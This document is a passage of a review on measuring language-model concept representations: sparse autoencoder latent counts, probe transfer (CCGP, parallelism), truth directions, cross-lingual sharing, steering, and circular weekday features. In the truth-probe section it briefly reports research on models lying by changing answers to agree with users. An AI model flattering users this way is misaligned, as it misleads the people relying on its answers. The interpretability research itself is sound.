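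Absorption can raise the count that Baker's method gives, even when the model's representation of the concept hasn't changed. Suppose an investigator has 1,000 sentences about France and 1,000 about other things, and a probe on all the latents makes no mistakes. In a small dictionary, a general latent is active for exactly the 1,000 sentences about France, so the count is 1. In a larger dictionary, separate latents are active instead of the general one for 200 sentences about Paris, 100 about wine and 100 about cycling. The general latent then detects only 600 of the 1,000 sentences about France, and its accuracy over all 2,000 sentences is 80%. Adding the Paris latent raises this to 90%, and adding the wine latent raises it to 95%, so the count is 3.

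Conversely, one latent can cover unrelated concepts. Peng and colleagues found a latent in an SAE with 4,096 latents that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. A count of latents per concept would include this shared latent in the total for each of the three.

### Random seeds and continuous concepts

A seed sets the random numbers from which an SAE's training starts. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs that differed only in their seed. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents were shared between runs. Two runs could still produce the same number of latents for a concept such as France, even if the latents themselves differed. But the counts could also differ, since one run might divide France by region into five latents and another by topic into four.

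Continuous concepts have no inherent number of latents. In 2024, Engels and colleagues reported that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the months of the year in a circle. Suppose a model places every date on a circle around the origin, and an SAE has latents with directions spaced evenly around it. If only one latent can be active at a time, the SAE rounds each date to the nearest direction. Four latents leave 18% of the variance unexplained, 12 (one per month) leave 2.3%, and 52 (one per week) leave 0.12%.

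Four latents can reconstruct every date on the circle exactly if two can be active at once. But a date midway between two of the four directions needs a total activity of 1.41 times the circle's radius, while a latent that points straight at that date needs only 1 times the radius. A strong sparsity penalty and a large dictionary therefore favour many latents for the time of year. The same would be true of latitude or temperature, if a model represents them as curves. Counting latents could make any of these concepts look much richer than a yes-or-no property that is equally important in the model.

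### Nested and tree-shaped dictionaries

Some researchers have redesigned SAEs to prevent splitting and absorption. A Matryoshka SAE has two or more nested dictionaries of increasing size. The smallest is trained to reconstruct the activation as well as it can by itself. Gaps in a general latent would make this reconstruction worse, so training favors keeping general latents intact and leaving the details to the larger dictionaries.

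Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE goes further by assigning each latent in the later layers of its dictionary to a parent. A child can be active only if its parent is, so a latent for Lily could not be active without the one for female names above it. The loss includes the reconstruction error at every level of the tree. On GPT-2, with dictionaries of about 24,000 latents, the tree and nested designs had about the same amount of splitting and absorption, and both had much less than an ordinary SAE that keeps the k most active latents.

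Finding the latent for France in a tree and counting its children could give a better count, but only if the children are about France. Earlier studies treated one latent as the parent of another if it was active whenever the other was. Cao and colleagues show that this test can fail badly. In one of their SAEs, a latent for words like "weekdays" and "morning" was weakly active whenever another latent responded to "Republican" or "Democrat", so the political latent qualified as its child. Another latent, which had no clear meaning, was active on 20% of all tokens and seemed to be the parent of most other latents.

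They therefore added a second condition, that the vectors of both parent and child point in a similar direction to that of a probe that detects when the child latent is active. Many more of the tree's pairs met this condition than pairs from other SAEs, but some of the tree's pairs did not.

The number of children is also a poor measure of detail because it depends partly on how often the parent is active. During training, the method moves dead children to new parents, using a target number of children for each parent. The target depends on the parent's capacity, which is the total loss over all the inputs for which it is active. The method chooses the targets so that the smallest capacity per child is as large as possible. If France has a capacity of 900 and Haiti 100, and there are ten children to share out, the best division is nine for France and one for Haiti. France would have nine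 times Haiti's capacity if it came up nine times as often with the same average loss. The tree also leaves many more latents dead than other designs do, which Cao and colleagues attribute to its rigid structure.

### Whether there are basic units to count

The strongest argument against counting latents is that they may not be basic units. Leask and colleagues argued this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They trained a second SAE on the latent directions of the first and found that many of these directions break down further. A latent for Einstein, for example, was a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Einstein could therefore count as one latent or three, and the first SAE's training does not determine which is right.

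Peng and colleagues argue for basic units, which they call atomic features. They assume that a model's vector for any text is a sum of directions for at most K atomic features, drawn from a much larger set. They prove that if enough combinations of features occur, this description is the only efficient one. Any other exact description needs at least K directions for some texts, and one that draws on a smaller set of directions needs at least 2K.

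Their example is a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. A single word for "tree by a pavement" would save effort. But describing a tree alone would then take that word plus another for "no pavement", which is no shorter than having separate words for trees and pavements.

A second theorem explains how real SAEs could differ so much if such units exist. An SAE that is too small for all the atomic features should still recover the most common ones in its training data, if its sparsity is right and its error is low enough. Such an SAE with m latents is certain to recover any feature whose frequency is at least C times the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common, where C is a constant. Larger SAEs add rarer features and keep the common ones. Splitting and absorption should then disappear once the SAE is large enough to have room for both the general and the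 specific feature.

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, using SAEs of nine sizes from 512 to 131,072 latents. They counted two latents as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes. 26% to 59% of directions matched between SAEs trained on different collections of text, compared with at most 15% for principal components. The SAEs detected both general and specific categories of prefixes, places and species best at one of the two largest sizes. Detection of the prefix "a" first got worse as the SAEs grew, then recovered.

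This is good evidence that much of what SAEs find recurs across training runs. It also weakens the common view that larger dictionaries only split concepts into smaller pieces. But the theorem guarantees far less than the 70% that Peng and colleagues observed. For instance, if the r-th most common feature's frequency is proportional to 1/r², the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size.

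Two latents with matching directions can also differ in what they detect. The latents for "a" in the SAEs with 512 and 2,048 latents both consist mainly of the same component, with weights of 0.91 and 0.92, so they would probably count as a match. But the one in the larger SAE misses three quarters of the "ab" cases it should detect. When Peng and colleagues matched latents by how similarly the latents responded to texts, the share that persisted was lower in both models, at 60% and 66%.

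The sparsity setting also matters. In the main tests, the smallest SAEs could use 32 latents per text and the largest 128. When the smaller ones could also use 128, the "a" latent no longer disappeared temporarily. Peng and colleagues suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. If so, an investigator could avoid much of it by choosing the right number, but the right number depends on how many features a typical text contains, which nobody knows for a language model. The results also may not apply to the activation at a single word such as "Haiti", because embedding models produce one vector per text.

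Counting only latents that recur across seeds, sizes or training texts would remove many accidental latents, but it would not make the comparison fair. Peng and colleagues found that more common latents were more likely to persist, so this filter would probably remove a larger share of Haiti's latents than of France's.

None of these approaches yet provides a stable unit for comparing concepts. Atomic features come closest, but even if they exist, a dictionary of fixed size would recover the most frequent ones first, so the count would again be biased towards France. An investigator would have to enlarge the dictionary until the counts for both countries stopped rising. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the count for San Francisco rose from 2 to 11 between the two largest dictionaries, with no sign of levelling off.

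## How widely a concept's representation transfers

Even a stable count of latents would measure only how detailed a concept's representation is. A model could have fifty latents for France and still represent it one way in political news and another way in football reports. To measure generality, an investigator has to test a representation outside the conditions in which they found it.

### Training in one condition and testing in another

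Suppose an investigator has sentences about French politics, Haitian politics, French sport and Haitian sport, and wants a probe to tell the two countries apart. The usual method is to train the probe on some sentences of each kind and test it on others. In the simplest form of cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP), a stricter measure, the investigator trains the probe on the political sentences and tests it on the sports sentences, then does the reverse and averages the two accuracies.

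The parallelism score measures the geometry behind this kind of transfer. Researchers subtract the average activation for Haitian politics from the average for French politics, then do the same for sport. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two differences. If it is 1, changing the country moves the activation in the same direction for both topics.

The table shows the average activations in three invented models.

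| Sentences | Shared code | Separate codes | Reversed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| French politics | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Haitian politics | −1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | −2, −1 |
| French sport | 1, −1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Haitian sport | −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2, −1 |
| Accuracy, training on both topics | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CCGP | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Parallelism score | 1 | 0 | −0.6 |

With the shared code, the first number gives the country in both topics. With separate codes, a probe trained on politics has weights (1, −1, 0, 0). It outputs 0 for every sports sentence, so it cannot distinguish the countries there. The weights (1, −1, 1, −1) work for both topics, but a probe learns them only if its training data includes both.

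With the reversed code, the second number gives the country in both topics. The first number is larger, and its sign for each country flips between politics and sport. A probe trained on politics has weights in the ratio 2 to 1, so it gives −3 for French sport and +3 for Haitian sport and is wrong every time. A CCGP far below 50% therefore means the information is present with its sign reversed. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* interprets one of its results this way. A decoder was trained to tell from brain activity whether a person's own position was on the left or right of a screen. When tested on the position of prey instead, it scored 73% for the prey the person had chosen and 32% for the prey they had not chosen.

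Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, developed both measures for recordings from monkeys' brains. They average CCGP over all ways of choosing the training conditions, and report the highest parallelism score over all ways of pairing the conditions. These choices can hide a reversed code. In the example, pairing French politics with Haitian sport, and French sport with Haitian politics, gives the difference (0, 2) both times, so the parallelism score is a perfect 1. CCGP averaged over all four splits is 50%. An investigator has to keep the topic the same within each pair to detect a reversal between topics.

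Bernardi and colleagues also tried the measures on a small network trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four. An ordinary linear probe could recover all of them almost perfectly from the last hidden layer, so decoding accuracy did not distinguish the two groupings the network had learned to report from the other 33. Only those two had a CCGP significantly above chance.

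The monkeys' task had two sets of rules, which switched without warning. When the monkeys made mistakes, CCGP for the current set of rules fell by 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and by about 7 in two prefrontal areas. Ordinary decoding accuracy also fell, by 5 to 7 points, though this drop was not statistically significant and the estimates were much noisier. Bernardi and colleagues contrast the two results, but they are weak evidence that mistakes affect only CCGP.

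### Inference in language models

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, adapted this task to text. On each trial, the model sees one of four nonsense words, such as "baf", and has to answer "left" or "right". The text then gives the correct answer and a reward. When the hidden rules switch, the correct answer reverses for all four words. A model that has learned this can change its answers to the other three words after one mistake, while a model that has learned each word separately has to relearn all four.

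Zeng and Wang ran 30 sessions with each of 11 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They counted a session as showing inference if the model did significantly better than chance on the first new word after the mistake, and 16.2% of sessions met this criterion. They then trained probes to identify the current rules from the models' activations for some words and tested the probes on other words.

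| Measure for the current rules | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe accuracy | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| CCGP | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Parallelism score | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The same measures for the word's identity were above 0.95 in both kinds of session, so inference was associated specifically with a more general representation of the rules. Model size may explain part of the difference, since larger models showed inference more often and tended to have higher scores.

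Zeng and Wang trained the models in two ways to test whether the geometry contributes to inference. Training on examples of the task raised the share of sessions with inference to 76.1%, but CCGP and the parallelism score also rose, so this result does not show which change caused the other. In the second experiment, they trained the models only to make the activation differences for the same change more parallel. The share still rose to 43.2%, without any training to predict answers. When they applied this training only to the higher layers, accuracy on the first new word rose by 21 points, compared with an insignificant 5 points for the lower layers.

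The second experiment is fairly good evidence that parallel geometry helps. But Zeng and Wang grouped the activations by each trial's correct rules, answer and reward, so the models may also have learned something about the answers. In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) found a related pattern in small networks that had to follow combinations of three rules. As the networks trained on simpler tasks, their parallelism score and their accuracy on the full combinations rose together.

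### Does one direction represent truth?

Truth is a good test of generality because a statement on any topic can be true or false. If a model has a single truth direction, a probe trained on statements about cities should also work for chemistry, arithmetic and lies. Researchers have tested this many times, with conflicting results. They usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gives 0.

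*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the most negative results. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, using seven sets of questions that included general knowledge, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred between three sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed to transfer between these and biology or mathematics. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. When the researchers forced probes to use as few activation coordinates as possible, most pairs shared less than 15% of their coordinates.

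"Orthogonal" overstates the result somewhat. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine below 0.02. The probes' failure to transfer is better evidence, since even a probe trained on six of the tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, were more optimistic, at least about capable models. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on their negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions. They also report transfer to question answering. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe could pass while making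 many mistakes.

These two papers measured slightly different things. Azizian and colleagues mainly tested whether a model represents the correctness of its own answer, whereas the negation test measures whether it represents the truth of a statement someone else wrote. A model could represent the truth of other people's statements well and still be poor at recognising its own mistakes in mathematics.

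### Why negation can reverse a probe

How well a probe transfers also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the negation test at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", was close to 0. Probes in the middle layers transferred well to negated statements.

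A possible explanation is that the early layers represent whether the city and country match. This is the same as truth for plain statements and the opposite for negated ones. The activations would then resemble the reversed code in the table, with "true" and "false" in place of France and Haiti, and "plain" and "negated" in place of politics and sport. The first number would represent whether the city and country match, and the second would represent truth.

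Suppose the first number shrinks in later layers while the second stays at 1. When the first number is 2, a probe trained on plain statements gets every negated statement wrong. When it reaches 1, the two numbers cancel and the probe can only guess. At 0.5, the probe gets every negated statement right. Poulis and colleagues found a similar change. At layer 7, a direction whose sign depends on negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, compared with about 10% for a general truth direction. At layer 12, each direction explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction explained more.

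This may explain part of the difference Bao and colleagues observed between models, since they used only one layer per model. For the two 8B models, that layer was 12 or 13, close to where the two directions were equally strong. A later layer might have transferred on more topics.

Probes for arithmetic and for statements that required the model to count several cities reached high accuracy in much later layers than probes for simple facts. Comparing two kinds of statement at a single layer could therefore make the representation of truth look less general than it is, because the model may have finished evaluating one kind but not the other.

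### Directions from general to specific

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models contain truth directions that vary in generality. Some work across all kinds of truth, some across a few, and some for only one. On this view, a probe trained on one kind of truth may pick up a mixture of these directions and fail on other kinds, even though a more general direction exists. With the reversed code, for example, a probe trained on politics fails completely on sport, although the second number works for both.

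In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes transferred well between five types of true and false statements (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). They did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) on two kinds of lying. In one, the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. In the other, a prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe trained on this second kind had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary statements. The labels may partly explain this below-chance score, since the "lies" in that training set were literally true.

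A single probe trained on all the types together worked well on every one of them. To separate general directions from specific ones, Ying and colleagues used a procedure of repeated removal:

1. Train a linear probe on all types of truth together and record its direction.
2. Subtract from each activation its component along that direction, so that no later probe can use it.
3. Train a new joint probe on what remains, and repeat. They extracted five general directions, all at right angles to one another.
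4. Do the same for smaller groups of types, to remove directions that only some types share.
5. Train a separate probe on what remains for each type, again removing each direction before looking for the next. They extracted four directions per type.

The first general direction classified 85% to 100% of examples correctly, depending on the type. The directions from the last step were accurate for their own type and close to chance for the others. In another experiment, the researchers removed the information that linear probes could use for one type, then trained new probes. Some of the new probes transferred to certain types but failed on others, which suggests that directions of intermediate generality also exist.

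A direction can work for every type even if the model doesn't use it as a general representation of the concept. With the separate codes in the table, the joint probe (1, −1, 1, −1) works for both topics, but it is only the sum of a politics probe and a sport probe. Similarly, Azizian and colleagues found that one probe trained on all seven of their tasks did almost as well as seven separate probes, and so did the sum of the separate probes.

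The number of general directions is better evidence. With the separate codes, the French–Haitian differences are (1, −1, 0, 0) for politics and (0, 0, 1, −1) for sport. Removing the joint direction leaves (½, −½, −½, ½) and (−½, ½, ½, −½). These are opposites, so any probe that is right about one topic is wrong about the other, and there can't be a second general direction. Ying and colleagues found five, which could mean that the types of truth share more than one direction, or that each type has several of its own that a joint probe can add together. The removal may also have been incomplete, since they acknowledge that the procedure is not ideal for erasing information.

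The hypothesis therefore reconciles some of the conflict by explaining how probes can fail between pairs of tasks while a joint probe succeeds. It does not show that the joint probe will work for a kind of truth absent from its training, as CCGP requires, and the tests by Azizian and colleagues on a seventh task suggest that it often won't. The reversal that Poulis and colleagues found needs a separate explanation, because it depends on the layer.

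Ying and colleagues argue that ordinary cosine similarity has made probes look more different than they are. They weight each direction by how much the test activations vary along it, and the resulting similarity explained 98% of the variance in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is partly expected, because the weighted similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe classifies those data almost perfectly, another with closely correlated scores will do well too. The weighted similarity is still useful for checking whether two probes with different weights read the same information.

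Training can also change how general a truth direction is. In the base version of the 70B model, probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of 0.74 on lies told to please a user. After further training turned the model into a chat assistant, the AUROC fell to 0.62.

### Sharing across languages

Translations offer another test of generality because the meaning stays the same while nearly all the words change. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) defines a language unification score, which compares the similarity of activations for the same meaning in different languages with the similarity for different meanings in the same language. If an English sentence about Haiti and its Haitian Creole translation have a similarity of 0.8, and two unrelated English sentences have a similarity of 0.6, the activations depend more on meaning than on language. If the figures were 0.5 and 0.7, language would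 matter more. In the paper's experiments, the score correlated with accuracy across languages at above 0.95.

Models may develop shared representations only gradually. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) followed BLOOM, a multilingual model, through its training. Early on, BLOOM often had separate detectors for the same grammatical property in different languages, such as one for the main verb that worked only in English. Many of these later merged into detectors that worked across languages.

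Sharing across languages does not clearly increase with model size. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared the parts of models that make verbs agree with their subjects in different languages. In some model families, these parts became more similar across languages as the models grew, while in others the similarity levelled off or changed little. Models that were about equally accurate in two languages could still differ in how much they shared between those languages. These results concern one grammatical task, so sharing for concepts such as Haiti could follow a different pattern.

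A model's activations can be similar across languages even if the model has no shared representation. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) trained a separate model on each of nine languages and used CKA to compare their activations for translated sentences. Similarity was clearly higher for translations than for randomly matched sentences. Because the models were separate, this similarity must come from what the languages and texts have in common. A single model could likewise have English and Creole representations of Haiti with the same internal arrangement but along different directions. A stronger test would be to train a probe for facts about countries on English activations and apply it unchanged to Creole ones.

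*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) measures whether the same learned units are active for English sentences and their Mandarin translations. The excess overlap was close to zero in GPT-2, whose training text was mostly English, and higher in the multilingual Llama and Qwen models.

### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A probe can predict information with perfect accuracy even when that information has no effect on the model's output. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, both +1 for France and −1 for Haiti, but the later layers use only the first. A probe could identify the country from either number. In a sentence about Haiti, changing the first number from −1 to +1 could make the model name Paris as the capital, while changing the second would not affect the output.

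An investigator can test whether a model uses a concept's representation by changing the activation x. If d is a concept direction of length 1, adding the concept gives x + αd, where α is the strength of the push, and removing it gives x − (x · d)d. The model then continues its calculation from the altered activation. The investigator measures generality by recording how wide a range of behaviour changes. For example, pushing the activation from Haiti towards France might change the model's answers about capitals, currencies and food, in both English and Creole. If it changed only answers about capitals in English, the direction would have a much narrower role.

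Ying and colleagues tested their truth directions this way in an 8B Llama model, using 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Adding a direction specific to one type of truth raised this ratio by about 5% on average. The general direction lowered it by about 7%, although it detected truth well. The improvements came from making the wrong answer less likely, and there was almost no effect where the model had initially preferred the wrong answer.

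These effects are small, but they show that probes and interventions can differ in how widely they work. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction might be only a combination of specific directions, and that the model might use only the specific ones. They also suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with the tendency to agree with users. Consistent with this, the direction specific to that tendency lowered the ratio even more.

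A model may still use a direction even if removing it has no effect. In the example with two numbers, suppose the later layers add them instead of using only the first. Setting either number to 0 then leaves the sign of the sum unchanged, so the answer stays the same even though both numbers contribute. The repeated removal described above suggests that this is a real concern, since probes could still detect truth after several directions had been removed.

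Researchers can also test whether a model uses a concept without finding a direction that represents it. In *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, An, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained language models on an artificial translation task, then on a second task with the same grammar but different words. Training on the first task raised the accuracy of T5, a Google model, on the second from 19% to 72%. When they changed the grammar of the first task but kept its words, accuracy on the second was only 16%. T5 must therefore have reused something about the grammar, though the experiment does not show where or how the model represents it.

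### When a broad effect is misleading

Changing a representation can have a broad effect even if the representation isn't general. A large enough change to an activation, in almost any direction, can move it far from anything the later layers normally receive, which may damage answers on every topic. The altered Claude named the Golden Gate Bridge even when asked about fast food, but this very broad effect isn't evidence that the bridge is relevant to fast food.

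One way to check for damage is to push equally far in random directions and compare the results. The investigator should also include questions that the concept shouldn't affect, such as arithmetic, and check that answers to the other questions change in the expected way. A France direction that makes the model give "euro" as Haiti's currency is more informative than one that makes it give "seven". *From Stories to Features* includes a test of this kind in seven languages. The test scores how strongly the text expresses the intended concept at three strengths of push, and how much the text mixes languages.

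The strength of the push should be comparable across concepts too. If France's direction needs a push of 10 to change an answer and Haiti's needs a push of 2, using 10 for both could damage the model's answers about Haiti and make Haiti's direction look more general than it is. It would be fairer to set each push to the typical difference in the model's activations between sentences with and without the concept, although this wouldn't rule out damage.

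A direction can also have a broad effect because it includes related concepts. Suppose the average difference between a model's representations of sentences about France and Haiti has a component of length 3 for the countries themselves and a perpendicular one of length 4 for Europe versus the Caribbean. The regional component then makes up 64% of the squared length. Adding the whole difference could change answers about climate, currency and football, mostly because of that component. Comparing France with Belgium and Haiti with Jamaica would remove much of it. Other differences would remain, such as wealth between Haiti and Jamaica, so the investigator would need several comparison countries to see which effects depend on France or Haiti themselves.

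## Whether concepts of different kinds can be compared

The hardest comparison is between concepts of different kinds, such as a city, an animal, a relation like "opposite of", a calendar day and a virtue. They have few attributes in common, and a model may store them differently. A difference between the scores for Port-au-Prince and honesty could therefore come from the model's representations or from how the measure treats cities and virtues. Psychologists have faced this problem for decades, and their methods carry over to concepts.

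### Construct validity and measurement invariance

Nobody can observe a property like anxiety directly, so a questionnaire that measures it can't be checked against a true value. In 1955, Cronbach and Meehl proposed judging such tests by their construct validity. Researchers state how the property should relate to other things, then check whether the scores behave that way. For example, anxiety scores should rise before an examination and have little to do with vocabulary size. Jacobs and Wallach brought this approach into machine learning in 2021, arguing that many harms from computer systems arise because a score measures something other than what its designers intended.

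One might expect a measure of detail to rise when a model learns new facts about a concept and to stay the same when the test sentences get longer. Several measures in earlier sections change with sentence length.

Comparing groups requires something more. A test has measurement invariance across two groups if people with the same amount of the property tend to get the same scores, whichever group they belong to. If s is the score, t the true amount and g the group, then

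P(s | t, g) = P(s | t)

For concepts, g would be the kind of concept and t the amount of detail. In 2023, Dorner and colleagues reported that comparisons between groups can fail badly when the groups are people and language models. On personality questionnaires, the models often gave "agree" as the answer both to statements describing introversion and to statements describing extraversion, so their scores can't mean the same thing as a person's.

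Invariance can also be partial. The Celsius and Kelvin scales have the same unit but different zeros, so a rise of 5 degrees is the same change on both, but a reading of 20 is a different temperature on each. If a measure of detail likewise had the same unit but different zeros for countries and virtues, one could compare the difference between France's and Haiti's scores with the difference between honesty's and modesty's, but not France's score with honesty's.

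### Which measures should agree

Campbell and Fiske proposed a test of validity in 1959. Researchers measure at least two properties, each by at least two methods, and correlate all the scores. Scores for the same property from different methods should correlate more strongly than scores for different properties, even when those come from the same method.

Suppose an investigator measures detail and generality for forty countries, using probes and interventions. The probe score for detail is the number of attributes that probes can read, and the intervention score is the number that the investigator can change one at a time. For generality, the scores are a probe's accuracy in new contexts and the share of contexts in which a push changes the answer. These correlations are invented:

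| | Detail, probes | Detail, interventions | Generality, probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail, interventions | 0.60 | | |
| Generality, probes | 0.35 | 0.15 | |
| Generality, interventions | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The two measures of detail correlate at 0.60 and the two measures of generality at 0.55, while the two probe scores correlate at only 0.35. This is a good result, because if the probe scores had correlated at 0.80 and the measures of detail at 0.20, the investigator would mostly have measured how well probes work on each country.

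To compare countries with virtues, the investigator would make a second table of correlations for forty virtues. A pattern similar to the one for countries wouldn't prove that the scores mean the same thing for both, because a nuisance factor such as word frequency could raise every correlation in both tables. A very different pattern would be strong evidence that the scores mean different things.

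### How format affects a score

Models may store different kinds of concept in different formats, which is one reason to doubt invariance. For example, a model might represent sizes as positions along a line, weekdays as positions on a circle, and kinds of animal as corners of a many-sided shape.

Suppose a model distinguishes seven sizes, seven days and seven kinds of animal. It represents the sizes as evenly spaced points on a line, the days as evenly spaced points on a circle, and the animals as points all equally far from each other, which requires six dimensions. If all the values are equally common, the model preserves log₂ 7 (about 2.8) bits about each concept, but other statistics differ greatly between the concepts.

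| | Sizes on a line | Days on a circle | Animals, all equally far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information preserved | 2.8 bits | 2.8 bits | 2.8 bits |
| Participation ratio | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Variance along the best single direction | 100% | 50% | 17% |
| Ways a linear probe can split the seven into two groups | 6 | 21 | 63 |

The last row matters when counting readable attributes. A linear probe, which draws a flat boundary, can divide the line in six places. On the circle, it can separate any run of neighbouring days, such as the weekend, from the rest, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday. It can separate any group of animals from the others. Testing many attributes could therefore turn up three times as many for animals as for days, although the model distinguishes seven items in each case.

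A concept direction can also leave out information about the concept. The average of seven days on a circle is the circle's centre, so subtracting the average of other sentences from the average of all weekday sentences gives a direction that doesn't indicate which day it is.

Hierarchies add another format. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) summarises work by Park and colleagues, who found that categories form shapes with corners and that hierarchical relations correspond to right angles between vectors. For example, if "animal" is at (3, 0) and "mammal" is at (3, 2), the step from one to the other is perpendicular to the "animal" direction. Both have the value 3 along that direction, so a mammal counts fully as an animal.

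A relation such as "opposite of" has no word at which to record an activation. Diera and Scherp therefore put pairs of words into short sentences, such as "A and B are connected", and averaged the activations over the whole sentence. They then used a linear probe to classify the second word as a synonym of the first, its opposite, a more general term, a more specific term, or unrelated. In the best layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe correctly classified 98% of opposites, 84% of more specific terms, 75% of more general terms and 74% of synonyms.

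It also recognised 93% of the unrelated pairs. (According to the paper's text, unrelated pairs scored below most of the relations, but in its table they scored above three of the four in both Llama and GPT-2.) "Unrelated" is the absence of a relation, so it would be odd to conclude that the model represents it more richly than synonymy. The score reflects how easy it is to tell a label from the other four.

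### Whether the weekdays form a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for a format other than a line. It calls a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude would split into two roughly independent numbers. Breeds of dog would split into separate yes-or-no features, since a dog is usually described as only one breed. A circle can't be split in either way. Its horizontal and vertical coordinates depend on each other, since the vertical one has to be zero when the horizontal one is at its maximum.

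To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century all ranked in the top 28 for irreducibility. Few of the other high-ranking groups had a clear interpretation, and Engels and colleagues don't know whether more such features exist.

They also tested whether models use the circles. On 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation at the day's name to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, and guessing would get 7 on average.

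Whether the space between two days represents anything is harder to determine. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" did, which suggests that the model represents time continuously. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea and found little support for it. They drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days, then moved activations along it at constant speed. When they did this in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's predictions barely changed near each day and changed rapidly in between. Near the output, the predictions changed more smoothly, which may be why an earlier study that intervened there found a continuous ring.

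They also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push out of the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Expressing uncertainty, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps either, because it moved the activation towards the centre of the circle instead of around it.

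Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days of the week behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. They note that part of the step-like pattern arises because the names of the days are possible output words. They also note that a concept with seven values is especially likely to look discrete, so colours might behave differently.

The two interpretations fit the same seven averages but imply very different amounts of detail. Seven states preserve 2.8 bits, while a continuous ring on which the model could distinguish every hour of the week would have 168 positions and preserve 7.4 bits.

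### One benchmark for six concepts

One can score each format by its effect on what a model writes, rather than choosing a format in advance. In *MaxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) did this for animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years in four models. For each concept, they collected unfinished sentences whose next word is a member of that concept, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is", and recorded the activation just before that word. Using ten methods, they then fitted shapes to these activations, including single directions, flat subspaces and, for days, a curve.

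To test a shape, they drew random points from it. For a point s and the model's current activation h, they replaced h with

(1 − α)h + αs

where α sets the strength, while the model answered an unrelated request. Another model then graded the responses from 0 to 2 on whether they mentioned the concept, read fluently and still answered the request. A fourth score measured how much of the concept's range the responses covered. The total is the harmonic mean of the four, so one weak score lowers it a lot. Scores of 2, 2, 2 and 0.5 give 1.14, when their ordinary average would be 1.63.

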